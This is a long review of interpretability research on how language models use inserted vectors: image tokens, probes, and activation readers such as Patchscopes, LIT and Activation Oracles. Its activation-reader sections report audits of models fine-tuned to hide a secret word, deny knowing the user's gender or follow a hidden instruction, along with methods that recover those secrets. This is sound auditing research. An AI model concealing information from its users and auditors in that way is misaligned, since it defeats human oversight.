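Language models often attend heavily to a few positions that carry little information, known as attention sinks. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found sinks among the image vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B. These sinks are nearly identical across photographs. Another 30% or so of the image vectors also vary little between photographs but receive little attention. Fan and colleagues call these vectors dead and the remaining 60% or so alive. They removed different groups of vectors and measured the model's average score on four kinds of benchmark.

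| Image vectors removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| Sinks | 52.8 |
| Dead vectors | 53.7 |
| As many vectors as the dead group, chosen at random from the others | 50.1 |

The sinks attracted a lot of attention, but the model did just as well without them, moving that attention to sinks in the text instead. For the dead vectors, low attention was a good indicator that the model didn't need them, since removing them did no harm.

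*The Narrow Gate* (2024) reports a similar contrast in Chameleon-7B, a model whose vocabulary includes image tokens, so it needs no inserted embeddings. The study identified positions that the text attends to strongly, then blocked that attention. Blocking attention to the 32nd image token left the score on general questions about pictures at 0.51, while blocking attention to the end-of-image marker cut it to 0.25.

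Attention can also show fairly well which vectors a model uses. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's image vectors by how much attention they received from the text. Blocking the text's access to the lowest 90% had little effect, whereas blocking the top 10% cut the score on TextVQA, a benchmark about writing in pictures, by more than half. The low-ranked vectors could still pass information to other image vectors, so they may matter indirectly.

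### Matching image vectors to words

Krojer and colleagues compared three ways of finding words for an image vector. The simplest picks the nearest token embeddings. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final state and lists the words the model would then predict. Their own method, LatentLens, compares the vector with the states the model computes for words in about three million captions.

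GPT-5 judged whether any of each vector's five best matches fitted the picture. On average across 15 models and all layers, it found a fitting match for 32% of vectors with token embeddings, 24% with the logit lens and 68% with LatentLens. The criterion was fairly generous, since it also allowed related concepts and things elsewhere in the picture. In one model whose projector had trained for only 100 steps, about 12% of the vectors already passed.

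A low percentage may reflect a problem with the method. LatentLens originally matched only about a third of the vectors in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that this was because a few text vectors were the nearest match for most image vectors, regardless of the picture. After they rescaled each dimension to correct for this, LatentLens matched roughly 50–80% of the vectors at every layer.

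Fan and colleagues set a much stricter standard, requiring the object's exact label to be among the five nearest token embeddings. Only about 2% of the vectors inside an object's marked box met this standard at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. But a vector can hold information that doesn't show up in its nearest tokens. When Fan and colleagues shrank objects to fit inside a single patch, the model recognised six of them, and for five of those six it also got the colour and the number right.

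Both studies found that image vectors at the input resemble the states of the language model's middle layers more than its token embeddings. Fan and colleagues tested whether this matters by training versions of LLaVA in which the image vectors skip the early layers. A version in which they enter at layer 5 scored 53.3, slightly above the original's 52.7, so the early layers apparently contributed little to processing the image.

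### Vectors that resemble no sensible word

*Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (Sun, Qian and Tsang, 2025) applies word-matching to Time-LLM, one of the forecasters that Tan and colleagues had simplified. Time-LLM combines each piece of a measurement series with vectors derived from word embeddings, which should make the result easier for a language model to process. The paper compares these aligned vectors with 160 words, half related to time series, such as "seasonality", and half unrelated, such as "book".

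The aligned vectors were not clearly closer to the related words. Many were closer to "forecast" than to "new", but they were also much closer to "Emma" and "Amazon" than to "three" and "ten". Some were closest to "beetle".

The model may still be able to use these vectors. Each layer multiplies its input by learned matrices, which can extract information from any direction they respond to, whether or not a word's embedding lies in that direction. Time-LLM also converts its final states directly into numbers, so it doesn't need to produce words. Tan and colleagues' shuffling test had already shown that its forecasts depended on the vectors. Soft prompts can also work without resembling meaningful words.

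Krojer and colleagues found that the readability of image vectors depends on the training task. They trained a model to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of image vectors with a fitting match was 34 percentage points lower than in a similar model trained on captions. The remaining matches were mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background".

Both internal and behavioural evidence indicate that Time-LLM neglects the text. With GPT-2 as the language model, attention in the last layer connected the measurements to the written prompt almost entirely through the prompt's first token. Replacing all the prompt's embeddings with random ones raised the squared error from 0.448 to 0.466 on one dataset and from 0.366 to 0.367 on another.

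### Probes and encoders that outperform the full model

Probes have often found information that a model's answers lack. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) showed models simple drawings and asked, for instance, whether two circles overlapped. The models often answered incorrectly, although linear probes could extract the necessary information from both the encoder's and the projector's output. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to the language model's output.

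The best-known comparison of this kind is *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025). One of its six tasks is to pick which of four labelled points in one photograph corresponds to a point marked in another. The paper compares the full models' answers with a direct readout of the encoders' vectors. The encoders did well, but the full models did much worse, often near chance.

Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that the language model degrades the information, but probes on the image states were about as accurate at every layer as probes on the encoder. The second was poor prompting, but training soft prompts of one, five and ten vectors helped only a little, and the gains soon levelled off. The remaining explanation was that the language model fails to use the information. Fine-tuning the encoder, projector and language model separately supported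 this, since tuning the language model helped most. The full models' multiple-choice answers also resembled the answers they gave without any image, which suggests that they were falling back on text.

A direct readout is an easier task than the full model's, though, because it can compare the vectors at the marked points, whereas the model must first find the points and connect them to the letters in the question. The language model is also the largest component, so fine-tuning it may help most even if other components are partly at fault. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found more variation across layers, with information useful for outlining objects building up over the first two thirds of the language model and then dropping steeply.

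In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors models make even when the evidence is present. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe applies the logit lens to the image vectors in the object's region at every layer. It measures how many competing words, such as other colours, rank below the correct one, and combines these scores to decide whether the evidence is present. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself.

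Both probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the true share μ:

μ ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing in the original picture) / P(probe finds nothing in a degraded picture).

Both probabilities refer to the model's errors. A degraded picture is one the experimenter has altered, for example by blurring the object. The formula assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the picture is degraded. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. If it finds nothing in about 69% of the degraded pictures, the bound is 1 − 0.156/0.69, which is close to the 77.5% the paper reports. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

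These figures are high, but "unused" covers several kinds of failure. The probe receives a box marking the object's location, whereas the model has to find the object. A model that attends to the wrong traffic light therefore counts as failing to use evidence about the right one. Veikherman and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the object's region. This corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't, which suggests that the probe detected information the model could use with help.

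Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, got a similar result with a related intervention. They used attention in the deep layers to find the regions of a picture that contained the evidence. Highlighting those regions raised accuracy in several model families without any training.

A probe can also succeed because of the text, since the states at positions after the question may already contain a guess based on the question's wording. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore warns that probes can overstate a model's use of the picture unless the experimenter also removes the image. The probes in *Encoded but Unused* avoid this problem because they examine only image vectors, which come before the question and so cannot receive information from it.

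Whether a model uses visual information may depend on whether it can put that information into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models matched shapes and other things much better when they had names, although probes found enough information for matching with or without names. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. But the language model isn't always the weak part. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in three models so that image vectors received less context from the rest of the picture, and the language model could largely make up for the loss.

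### Blocking and replacing states

Early blocking experiments seemed to conflict about how information travels from a picture to an answer. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found signs that LLaVA-1.5's final position gets information about objects directly from the image positions. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that picture descriptions failed completely when the question's positions couldn't attend to the image, even though the positions generating the description still could. When only the generating positions were blocked from the image, the F1 score was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

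Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, explain much of this disagreement by comparing blocking with patching. In patching, the researchers run a model on two pictures with the same question but different answers, then copy states from the second run into the first. They measure how far this moves the model towards the second answer, ỹ:

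(P(ỹ after patching) − P(ỹ in the first run)) / (P(ỹ in the second run) − P(ỹ in the first run)).

A score of 1 means the copied states were enough to produce the second answer as confidently as the second picture did. In another version, they copied the states at all the text positions at every layer and counted how often the answer followed the copied states rather than the image positions. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Its last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the final position or the other text positions cannot attend to the image.

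| Task and pictures | Accuracy with image | Without image | Answers following the copied text states | Final position blocked | Text positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, drawings | 100.0% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object, photographs | 97.9% | 9.6% | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position, drawings | 100.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, photographs | 85.1% | 26.4% | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
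| Location in the picture, drawings | 100.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location in the picture, photographs | 55.7% | 22.7% | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Text states here are the vectors at the positions of the question's words. These vectors already contain information from the picture, so following them is not the same as falling back on the accompanying text. The model's low accuracy without images also shows that it needed the pictures for all these tasks.

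On the naming task, patching shows that the final position normally reads the object from the image positions, but blocking that connection does not hurt performance. The model apparently uses information stored at the text positions instead. To test whether this information was enough, Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and copied in text states from a run with the real picture. The model still named every object in the drawings and 81.9% of those in the photographs.

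An experimenter who blocked only the direct route would wrongly conclude that the model never used it. A large drop after blocking is good evidence that a route matters, but a small drop may mean that the model used another route instead. The route can also depend on the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers, object naming relied more on the text positions.

Their blocking also left some routes open. Cutting the final position off from the text positions barely hurt performance on any task, but they didn't block the special tokens in the prompt. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the image keys and values in individual attention heads and found that much of the image information went to tokens that mark the start of the model's reply, so such tokens may have served as another route.

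In *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs* (WACV 2026), Jeong and Song made controlled changes to the projected image vectors inserted into LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2 and measured how the models' output shifted. The vectors occupied a narrow region with few effective dimensions. They dominated the output in some models, while the language model had more influence in others. The study treats each image as a single vector, although LLaVA inserts many. As with the silent audio clips, a shift in output shows only that the model is sensitive to the vector.

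### Predicting which answers are mirages

*Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's internal states reveal that it answered without relying on the picture it was given. Nobody can directly observe whether a model relied on a picture, so the study compares its replies with and without the picture. A reply given with the picture counts as mirage-like if the reply without it has the same answer and similar wording (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between word counts). It counts as not mirage-like if the reply without the picture expresses uncertainty about the missing image or says that the question can't be answered. If the two replies otherwise differ, the study treats the case as ambiguous.

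GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, which produced some pairs with the same picture and nearly the same question but different labels. Linear probes then predicted the label from the states. The baseline was a simple classifier given only the words of the reply. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks combined, with probes on each layer's main output.

| Model and training data | Linear probe | Words of the reply | Probe on the difference between the two runs |
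|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, matched pairs | 72.2% | 64.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, matched pairs | 61.2% | 52.2% | 77.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, all examples | 71.4% | 75.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all examples | 59.0% | 72.8% | 84.4% |

With matched pairs, the linear probe beat the baseline by seven to nine points, so the states contain some information about the label that the words of the reply don't. With all examples, the baseline did better, which means a probe could succeed there by picking up on wording.

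The last column is the hardest to interpret, although its results look the most impressive. This probe receives the states with the picture minus those without it. The labels depend on whether the two replies are nearly the same or the reply without the picture is a refusal. The states without the picture presumably reflect that refusal, so the probe may be detecting the difference that defined the label.

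Even a perfect prediction of the label wouldn't show how the model reached its answer, because a model that used the picture may give the same answer without it. The other label depends on whether the model reports that a picture is missing, which is weak evidence of how it uses a picture when given one.

*Mirage Probes* suggests that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and another in which it behaves as though it had seen a picture that isn't there. Its evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where 98% of the questions with mirage-like replies seemed to need the image and the wording gave little help with the answer. But many VQA-RAD questions call for a yes or no, so a model with a default answer would often give the same reply twice. The paper presents the two kinds as a hypothesis and describes its evidence as correlational. Testing the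 hypothesis would require changing the states that the probes identify and checking whether the answers change.

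## Models that read another model's activations

The vectors inserted into an activation reader are activations from another language model, here called the target. An investigator might ask the reader what topic the target is processing or what secret its developers trained it to keep.

Activation readers are harder to test than image or audio models, because their vectors come from text that the investigator already has. Suppose the target processes the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader answers that this person comes from Pakistan. The reader may have found a fact that the target learned about him, or it may have recovered only the name from the vectors and guessed the country, which anyone could do from the sentence. The reader used the vectors in both cases, but the investigator learned something about the target only in the first.

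The reader model receives the investigator's question along with vectors that the target model produced while processing a separate source text. The reader can use these vectors well and still report only information that was already in the source text.

### How the readers work

Patchscopes needs no training if the reader is a copy of the target. The investigator runs the target on the source text and takes the vector at the last token from one layer. The copy then receives a prompt such as "The official currency of x". The investigator replaces the copy's vector at "x" in some layer with the target's vector, and the copy completes the sentence. Because the two models have the same weights, the copy can process the target's vector much as it would its own.

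Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) takes the vectors at every token of the source text, again from one layer, and puts them into the reader's first layer along with a question. The reader starts as an ordinary language model and is trained on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about such vectors. In a typical training example, the source text tells an assistant to talk like a pirate, and the question is about the assistant's tone.

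Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend this method. Their prompt gives the number of the layer the vectors came from, then one placeholder per vector, then the question. After the reader's second layer, they add each target vector v to the reader's vector h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The factor ‖h‖/‖v‖ scales the added vector v to the length of h, the vector already there. In a version that replaced h instead of adding to it, as LIT does, the vectors at the placeholders grew by a factor of up to 100,000 during training.

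An Activation Oracle's training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about an assistant's instructions, taken from LatentQA
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- 600,000 passages in which the reader receives the vectors for a few tokens and has to predict the tokens before or after them

The third kind needs no human labels, and the answer never includes the tokens whose vectors the reader receives. Training changes only small additions to the reader's weights (LoRA) and takes about ten hours on one processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. All the training vectors come from the unmodified target.

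### Giving a model the source text instead

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether activation readers need the vectors to pass the usual tests. They tested Patchscopes and LIT on general-knowledge questions from earlier work. In one example, the source text is a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the reader must name the official currency. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens.

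For comparison, the same language model received the source text and the question in ordinary words, with no vectors. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over vectors from the target model's layers 1 to 15.

| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Source text, no vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
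| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The trained reader, LIT, only matched the model that had the source text. With Ministral 8B, another open model, it did somewhat worse (0.61 against 0.68), and Patchscopes averaged 0.27. With Llama, LIT scored higher than the model that had the source text on both athlete questions, but with Ministral it scored lower on the question about sports.

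Patchscopes scored poorly despite a generous scoring rule. Li and colleagues inserted each vector into each of the reader model's 32 layers in turn and counted the result as correct if any of the 32 answers was right. The scores were also unstable. When they ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

Unlike the text-only tests of image and audio models, this comparison replaces the missing vectors with the source text. Without the vectors or the source text, the model couldn't tell which country's currency the question is about, so LIT's 0.79 on currencies shows that it reads the vectors. But the tie means these questions can't show whether the reader gets anything from the vectors beyond what is in the source text. Once the reader knows the country is New Zealand, it can get the currency's name from its own weights, which contain that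 fact just as the target's do.

The wording of the question can still override the vectors. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to some questions, which lowered accuracy, especially for LIT. In the New Zealand example, the reader replied that the currency is actually the New Zealand dollar when the question tentatively suggested the forint, but it agreed when the question stated that the currency must be the shekel. This is a small version of the conflict test, and an investigator could get the same result by accident by asking leading questions.

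### Reconstructing the source text

If the vectors contain the source text almost word for word, a reader model could answer by recovering the text and then applying its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested whether the text can be recovered by training separate models to reconstruct it from vectors in the target's layer 15. They trained these models on 8.8 million web passages and tested them on texts from the general-knowledge questions.

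Reconstructions from every token's vector were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording. The better of two models scored 13 when given only the last token's vector. It often kept the structure of a phrase but got the names wrong. For instance, it turned a phrase about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into one about a move to the Emirates Stadium that year.

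They then gave each reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which answered the questions without any vectors. With reconstructions from all the vectors, it averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as LIT. With reconstructions from a single vector, it averaged 0.31, below the 0.38 for Patchscopes, but Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question. With one attempt, using a vector from the same layer (15), Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

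These results show that recovering the source text would be enough to get LIT's scores. They don't show whether LIT reconstructs the text internally, or whether it gets other information from the vectors. They are also no evidence that activation readers ignore the vectors, because reconstructing the text requires reading them.

### When only the target has learned the facts

To test whether the reader uses the target's activations, the target must contain information that is absent from both the source text and the reader. Li and colleagues created 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. The source text contained only "My name is" followed by a name, and the reader had to give that person's attributes.

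The data has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, so Aziz becomes a French skier. The third uses invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays zephyrball.

On the first version, LIT named the right country for 72% of people with Llama and 100% with Ministral, compared with 36% and 3% for a model given only the sentence. This gap is not enough to conclude that LIT extracted facts from the target, because the comparison model scored low partly by refusing to answer or using up its 20 tokens on other words, which it did often. On the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3% with Llama and 1% with Ministral.

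LIT's wrong answers followed a pattern. The table shows how often it gave each kind of answer when it read a Llama target trained on the shuffled biographies.

| Attribute | Answer the target had learned | Answer that fits the name |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% |

The reader model apparently recovered the name from the vectors and then answered from its own associations with that name. This answer would have looked like a fact about the target model, although the target had learned something different.

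Patchscopes did better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games. This may be because it was scored as correct if any of 32 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a guess that is right only 1% of the time would be right at least once in 28% of cases (1 − 0.99³²). When Li and colleagues asked an ordinary model the same questions 32 times without any vectors, it scored 19% on both attributes.

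On the invented version, both readers scored zero on every attribute, although the target could recall between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute. A reader would have difficulty producing a word like "Veloria" from a vector if it had never encountered the word, so Li and colleagues also trained the reader on facts about the invented world. This second test used 200 people but at most ten possible answers per attribute. On people left out of the reader's training, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes averaged 35%.

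However, the readers did just as well when the target had never learned about the invented world, averaging 27% and 37%. A reader that used only what the target had learned would have scored zero, so the scores must come from what the readers themselves had learned, including guesses among the few possible answers.

The experiment is less conclusive about whether readers *can* extract such facts, because the vectors may not have contained them. A model stores facts in its weights, and processing the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not require it to retrieve his favourite drink. A probe trained on the target's vectors averaged only 25% on the 200-person version, about the same as LIT, even though the target could recall most of the attributes when prompted for them. Readers' tendency to give a plausible answer when the vectors lack the fact is still a serious fault in a tool for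 auditing models.

In another experiment, the vectors did convey a little of the target's own processing. The source text listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is", so the target had to work out the name. A reader that had learned different attributes for the same people produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. It did best with vectors from the last layers, where the target was already about to output the first name. Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens would be a simpler way to get that information.

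Using a reader with different weights from the target would make it easier to tell which model's knowledge an answer reflects. Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral to read Llama's vectors, but Ministral's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was between 0% and 20%. They suggest that inadequate training may be the cause.

### What Activation Oracles recover

Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this work with a similar test. They made their own set of 100 fictional people with shuffled attributes, then fine-tuned copies of several models on 50,000 biographies and interviews. Again, the source text contained only a name. The readers had trained only on vectors from the original models, so they had no chance to learn the facts themselves.

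On the three open models, an untrained reader got about 5% of the attributes right, and a reader with the full training got about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, where the training method was somewhat different, accuracy was 35%. Many attributes were shared by only three to five of the 100 people, so a reader that repeated a common answer would score low, and the shuffling prevents it from using names as clues. The gain over the untrained reader is therefore reasonable evidence that the trained reader recovered some facts from the target's weights, though not many. A further control would give the trained reader vectors from the original models, which never learned the facts, and check that its score falls.

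The target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so their ability to use the facts they had learned depended on the question format. For Llama and Qwen, the readers did better than the targets on yes-or-no questions, so the targets' vectors may contain information that the targets fail to use in that format.

The other tests come from earlier work on models trained to conceal information. In one, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B was trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The researchers told the target to reveal the word, and it refused. The reader then received the vectors and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that examines a model's internals.

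In a second test, models had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying knowledge of the user's gender. The reader identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third, the reader reported a hidden instruction correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the target's internals. This third test is weaker evidence of reading beyond the source text, because the prompt contained the instruction in base64, a standard encoding that some language models can decode. On two of the three tests, Activation Oracles matched or beat the best methods that only question the target.

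Another experiment removes the source text's contribution more directly. Karvonen and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and the original model the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the reader the difference between the two models' activations. Because the request was the same, the difference mostly reflects fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the reader's descriptions pointed to finance, although the joke had nothing to do with it.

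An automated investigator used these descriptions to infer the topic of each model's fine-tuning. It averaged about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the general topic but did not notice that the advice was harmful. Existing methods for comparing the two models' vectors did equally well. Most of the fine-tuned models behaved normally outside their topic, so a higher score may not have been possible.

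Training on more varied data seems to help. On Qwen3-8B, a reader trained only on questions about an assistant's instructions did poorly at recovering personal facts and secret words, and adding the other two kinds of example improved it a lot. But Activation Oracles still guess often and aren't trained to express doubt. An investigator who doesn't know the secret can't easily tell which 21% of the answers are correct.

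### Readers that stop naming one word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that a reader does worse if it trains on vectors from the model it will examine. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained Activation Oracles on vectors from each copy, using the same questions and answers, and compared them with a base reader trained on the original model.

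The table shows how often the readers named the exact word, averaged over the five words. The targets had learned to give hints, and their fine-tuning included no ordinary conversation. The rows differ in what the target was doing when the researchers collected its vectors.

| Target's situation | Base reader | Reader trained on a target with another word | Reader trained on a target with the same word |
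|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Facing a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed, neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main comparison (94%, 71% and 35%) matches the first row. In that row, the hint may give the word away, so a reader could succeed by recovering the text of the hint and guessing the word from it. The neutral replies rule this out, because the researchers made every target answer a request for a hint with the same kind of phrase, such as "I understand", which contains no clue to the word.

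The base reader named the secret word after 68% of neutral replies, which is some of the best evidence that an Activation Oracle can report something absent from the source text. It was trained only with the original model, so it had never received vectors from a target with a secret word. It scored 0% on unrelated questions, so it doesn't produce these five words by default. But its success depends heavily on the target. When the targets had learned to refuse requests instead of giving hints, it named the word after only about 2% of neutral replies.

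Training on any fine-tuned target made the readers worse, and training on a target with the same secret word made them worse still. Bersia and Gaintseva showed that this additional loss is specific to the word by using a target with two secret words, leaf and moon, so that every reader received the same vectors. When the target gave hints, the reader trained on each word's model assigned that word a lower probability than the other readers did. The base reader assigned 6.0% to "leaf" and 32.0% to "moon", the reader trained on the leaf model assigned 1.1% and 23.9%, and the reader trained on the moon model assigned 6.9% and 14.3%.

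The information still reached these readers. When the target gave hints, a probe on the readers' internal vectors was about 93% accurate at identifying which of the five words the target was hiding, nearly the same as for the base reader. This result alone is not decisive, because a probe can succeed by detecting which fine-tuned copy the vectors came from, without finding anything that means "leaf".

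Removing the trained additions from layers 18 to 23 of a reader's 36 layers provided stronger evidence. This raised the probability of the missing word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag", it went from about 25% to 73%. The rest of the network could therefore still use the information, but training had changed the middle layers in a way that made the word less likely to appear in the answer.

This fault comes from how the readers turn their vectors into words, not from relying on the accompanying text. The question, "What is the secret word in this text?", suggests no particular answer. When the target gave hints, even the source text pointed to the right word, but the readers still missed it.

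The readers can't have inherited the target's training to keep the secret, because they were built from the original Qwen3-8B. More plausibly, the reader learned to discount traces of the word because they were present throughout its training vectors but never helped to answer a training question. That would fit the smaller loss of accuracy when half of the target's fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, since this mix may have left a weaker trace. With the mixed data, accuracy on hints was 78% for the base reader, 73% for readers trained on other words and 66% for readers trained on the same word. The differences were also small for targets trained to refuse. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one model and five words, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are.

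The affected readers gave little sign that anything was wrong. In one set of hints about "leaf", the leaf-trained reader gave its preferred answer an average probability of 86%, compared with 80% for the base reader. But its probability for "leaf" was only 28%, compared with the base reader's 63%. An auditor who judged reliability by confidence would therefore trust the less reliable reader here.

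## Cases in which models do read the inserted embedding

The clearest evidence that a model reads an inserted embedding comes from tasks in which the text can't supply the answer. For example, LLaGA classified papers from graph tokens alone, and Activation Oracles recovered facts that only the target model had learned. In the experiments below, the language model was also frozen, so it was never trained to read the inserted vectors.

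### Whole passages from one or two vectors

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025) measured how much text a single vector can make a frozen model produce. They placed one trainable vector before a passage and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. This is prompt tuning applied to one passage instead of a task. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method worked for passages of 1,568 tokens, about 1,200 words. Stories published after the models' release gave the same result as old books, so the models had not simply memorised the passages.

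Like the early EEG-to-text tests, this test used teacher forcing, so the model received the correct preceding tokens at each step. Those tokens can't explain the result, because the method also worked for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which are almost impossible to predict from the preceding words. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) used a similar method and counted the passages in which the model predicted every token correctly. When a model does this, it also reproduces the whole passage when continuing from its own words. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages in the paper's three main test sets, including 40 that averaged more than 200 tokens.

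Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed all preceding text. Their input is a vector e followed by N − 1 copies of a second vector m, and the model must predict all N tokens of the passage in a single pass. The table gives the longest passages for which each method reached 99% accuracy.

| Model | One vector, books | One vector, random words | Two vectors in one pass, books | Two vectors in one pass, random words |
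|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 128 | 90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 362 | 256 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 512 | 362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 724 | 512 |

The one-pass method needs two different vectors. When the input was N copies of a single vector, Llama 3.2 1B got only 45% of the tokens right in two-token passages. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that one of the two vectors may serve as an attention sink. Repeating one vector also limits the model because attention averages the values at the positions it can reach, and an average of identical values is the same whatever the weights. In Llama models, position affects only these weights, so N copies of one vector produce the same prediction N times. A different first vector solves the problem because its weight in the average can change from one position to the next.

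Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why a model neglects a vector. An input vector of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could in theory specify about 3,860 tokens from the model's vocabulary (4,096 × 16 / log₂(128,256)). The experiments reached a substantial fraction of that.

However, they don't show that a projector could produce such vectors. Each vector results from many gradient steps, sometimes thousands, on the passage it reproduces. A projector has to map a new item to a suitable vector in one step, without testing whether that vector works. According to Kuratov and colleagues, methods that use a trained encoder can usually compress at most about ten tokens into each vector without loss.

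The fitted vectors may also be hard for an encoder to learn to produce. Fitting the same passage from different random starting values gives single vectors that are far apart, and points on the straight line between two of them reproduce the passage poorly. Mezentsev and Oseledets are more hopeful about their own method because they found that its solutions for one passage form connected regions.

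Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tested the connection to an encoder more directly by pulling the first of the two vectors, during fitting, towards the embedding that a separate text encoder produces for the passage. With a weak pull, the model usually reproduced the passage, but the vector ended up almost unrelated to the encoder's embedding. A strong pull made the two more similar but the reproduction much worse. A looser requirement, that passages with similar embeddings should get similar vectors, did not harm reproduction in this way. An encoder's output might therefore be useful as a starting point but not readable by a frozen model without changes.

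Sastre and Rosá got the model to reproduce passages from their vectors, but could not get it to use the vectors for anything else without fine-tuning it.

### Proteins that the prompt doesn't name

Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026), in *AI Mindmeld*, designed vectors that can be used to answer many different questions. Their Latent Interconnect Protocol (LIP) links encoders for scientific data to a frozen language model through trained projectors called connectors. They linked three protein encoders and three small-molecule encoders to Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. In a typical prompt, the model receives an unknown protein as an embedding, without its name or sequence, and must say whether the protein binds DNA.

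The protein takes up one position. The input vector there is a learned constant, identical for every protein, and the information about the protein enters at six later layers. At each of these layers, the connector computes δ = Wz + b from the standardised encoder vector z. It then mixes the direction of δ with that of h, the vector already at that position:

u = (1 − α)·h/‖h‖ + α·δ/‖δ‖, and h′ = ‖h‖·u/‖u‖.

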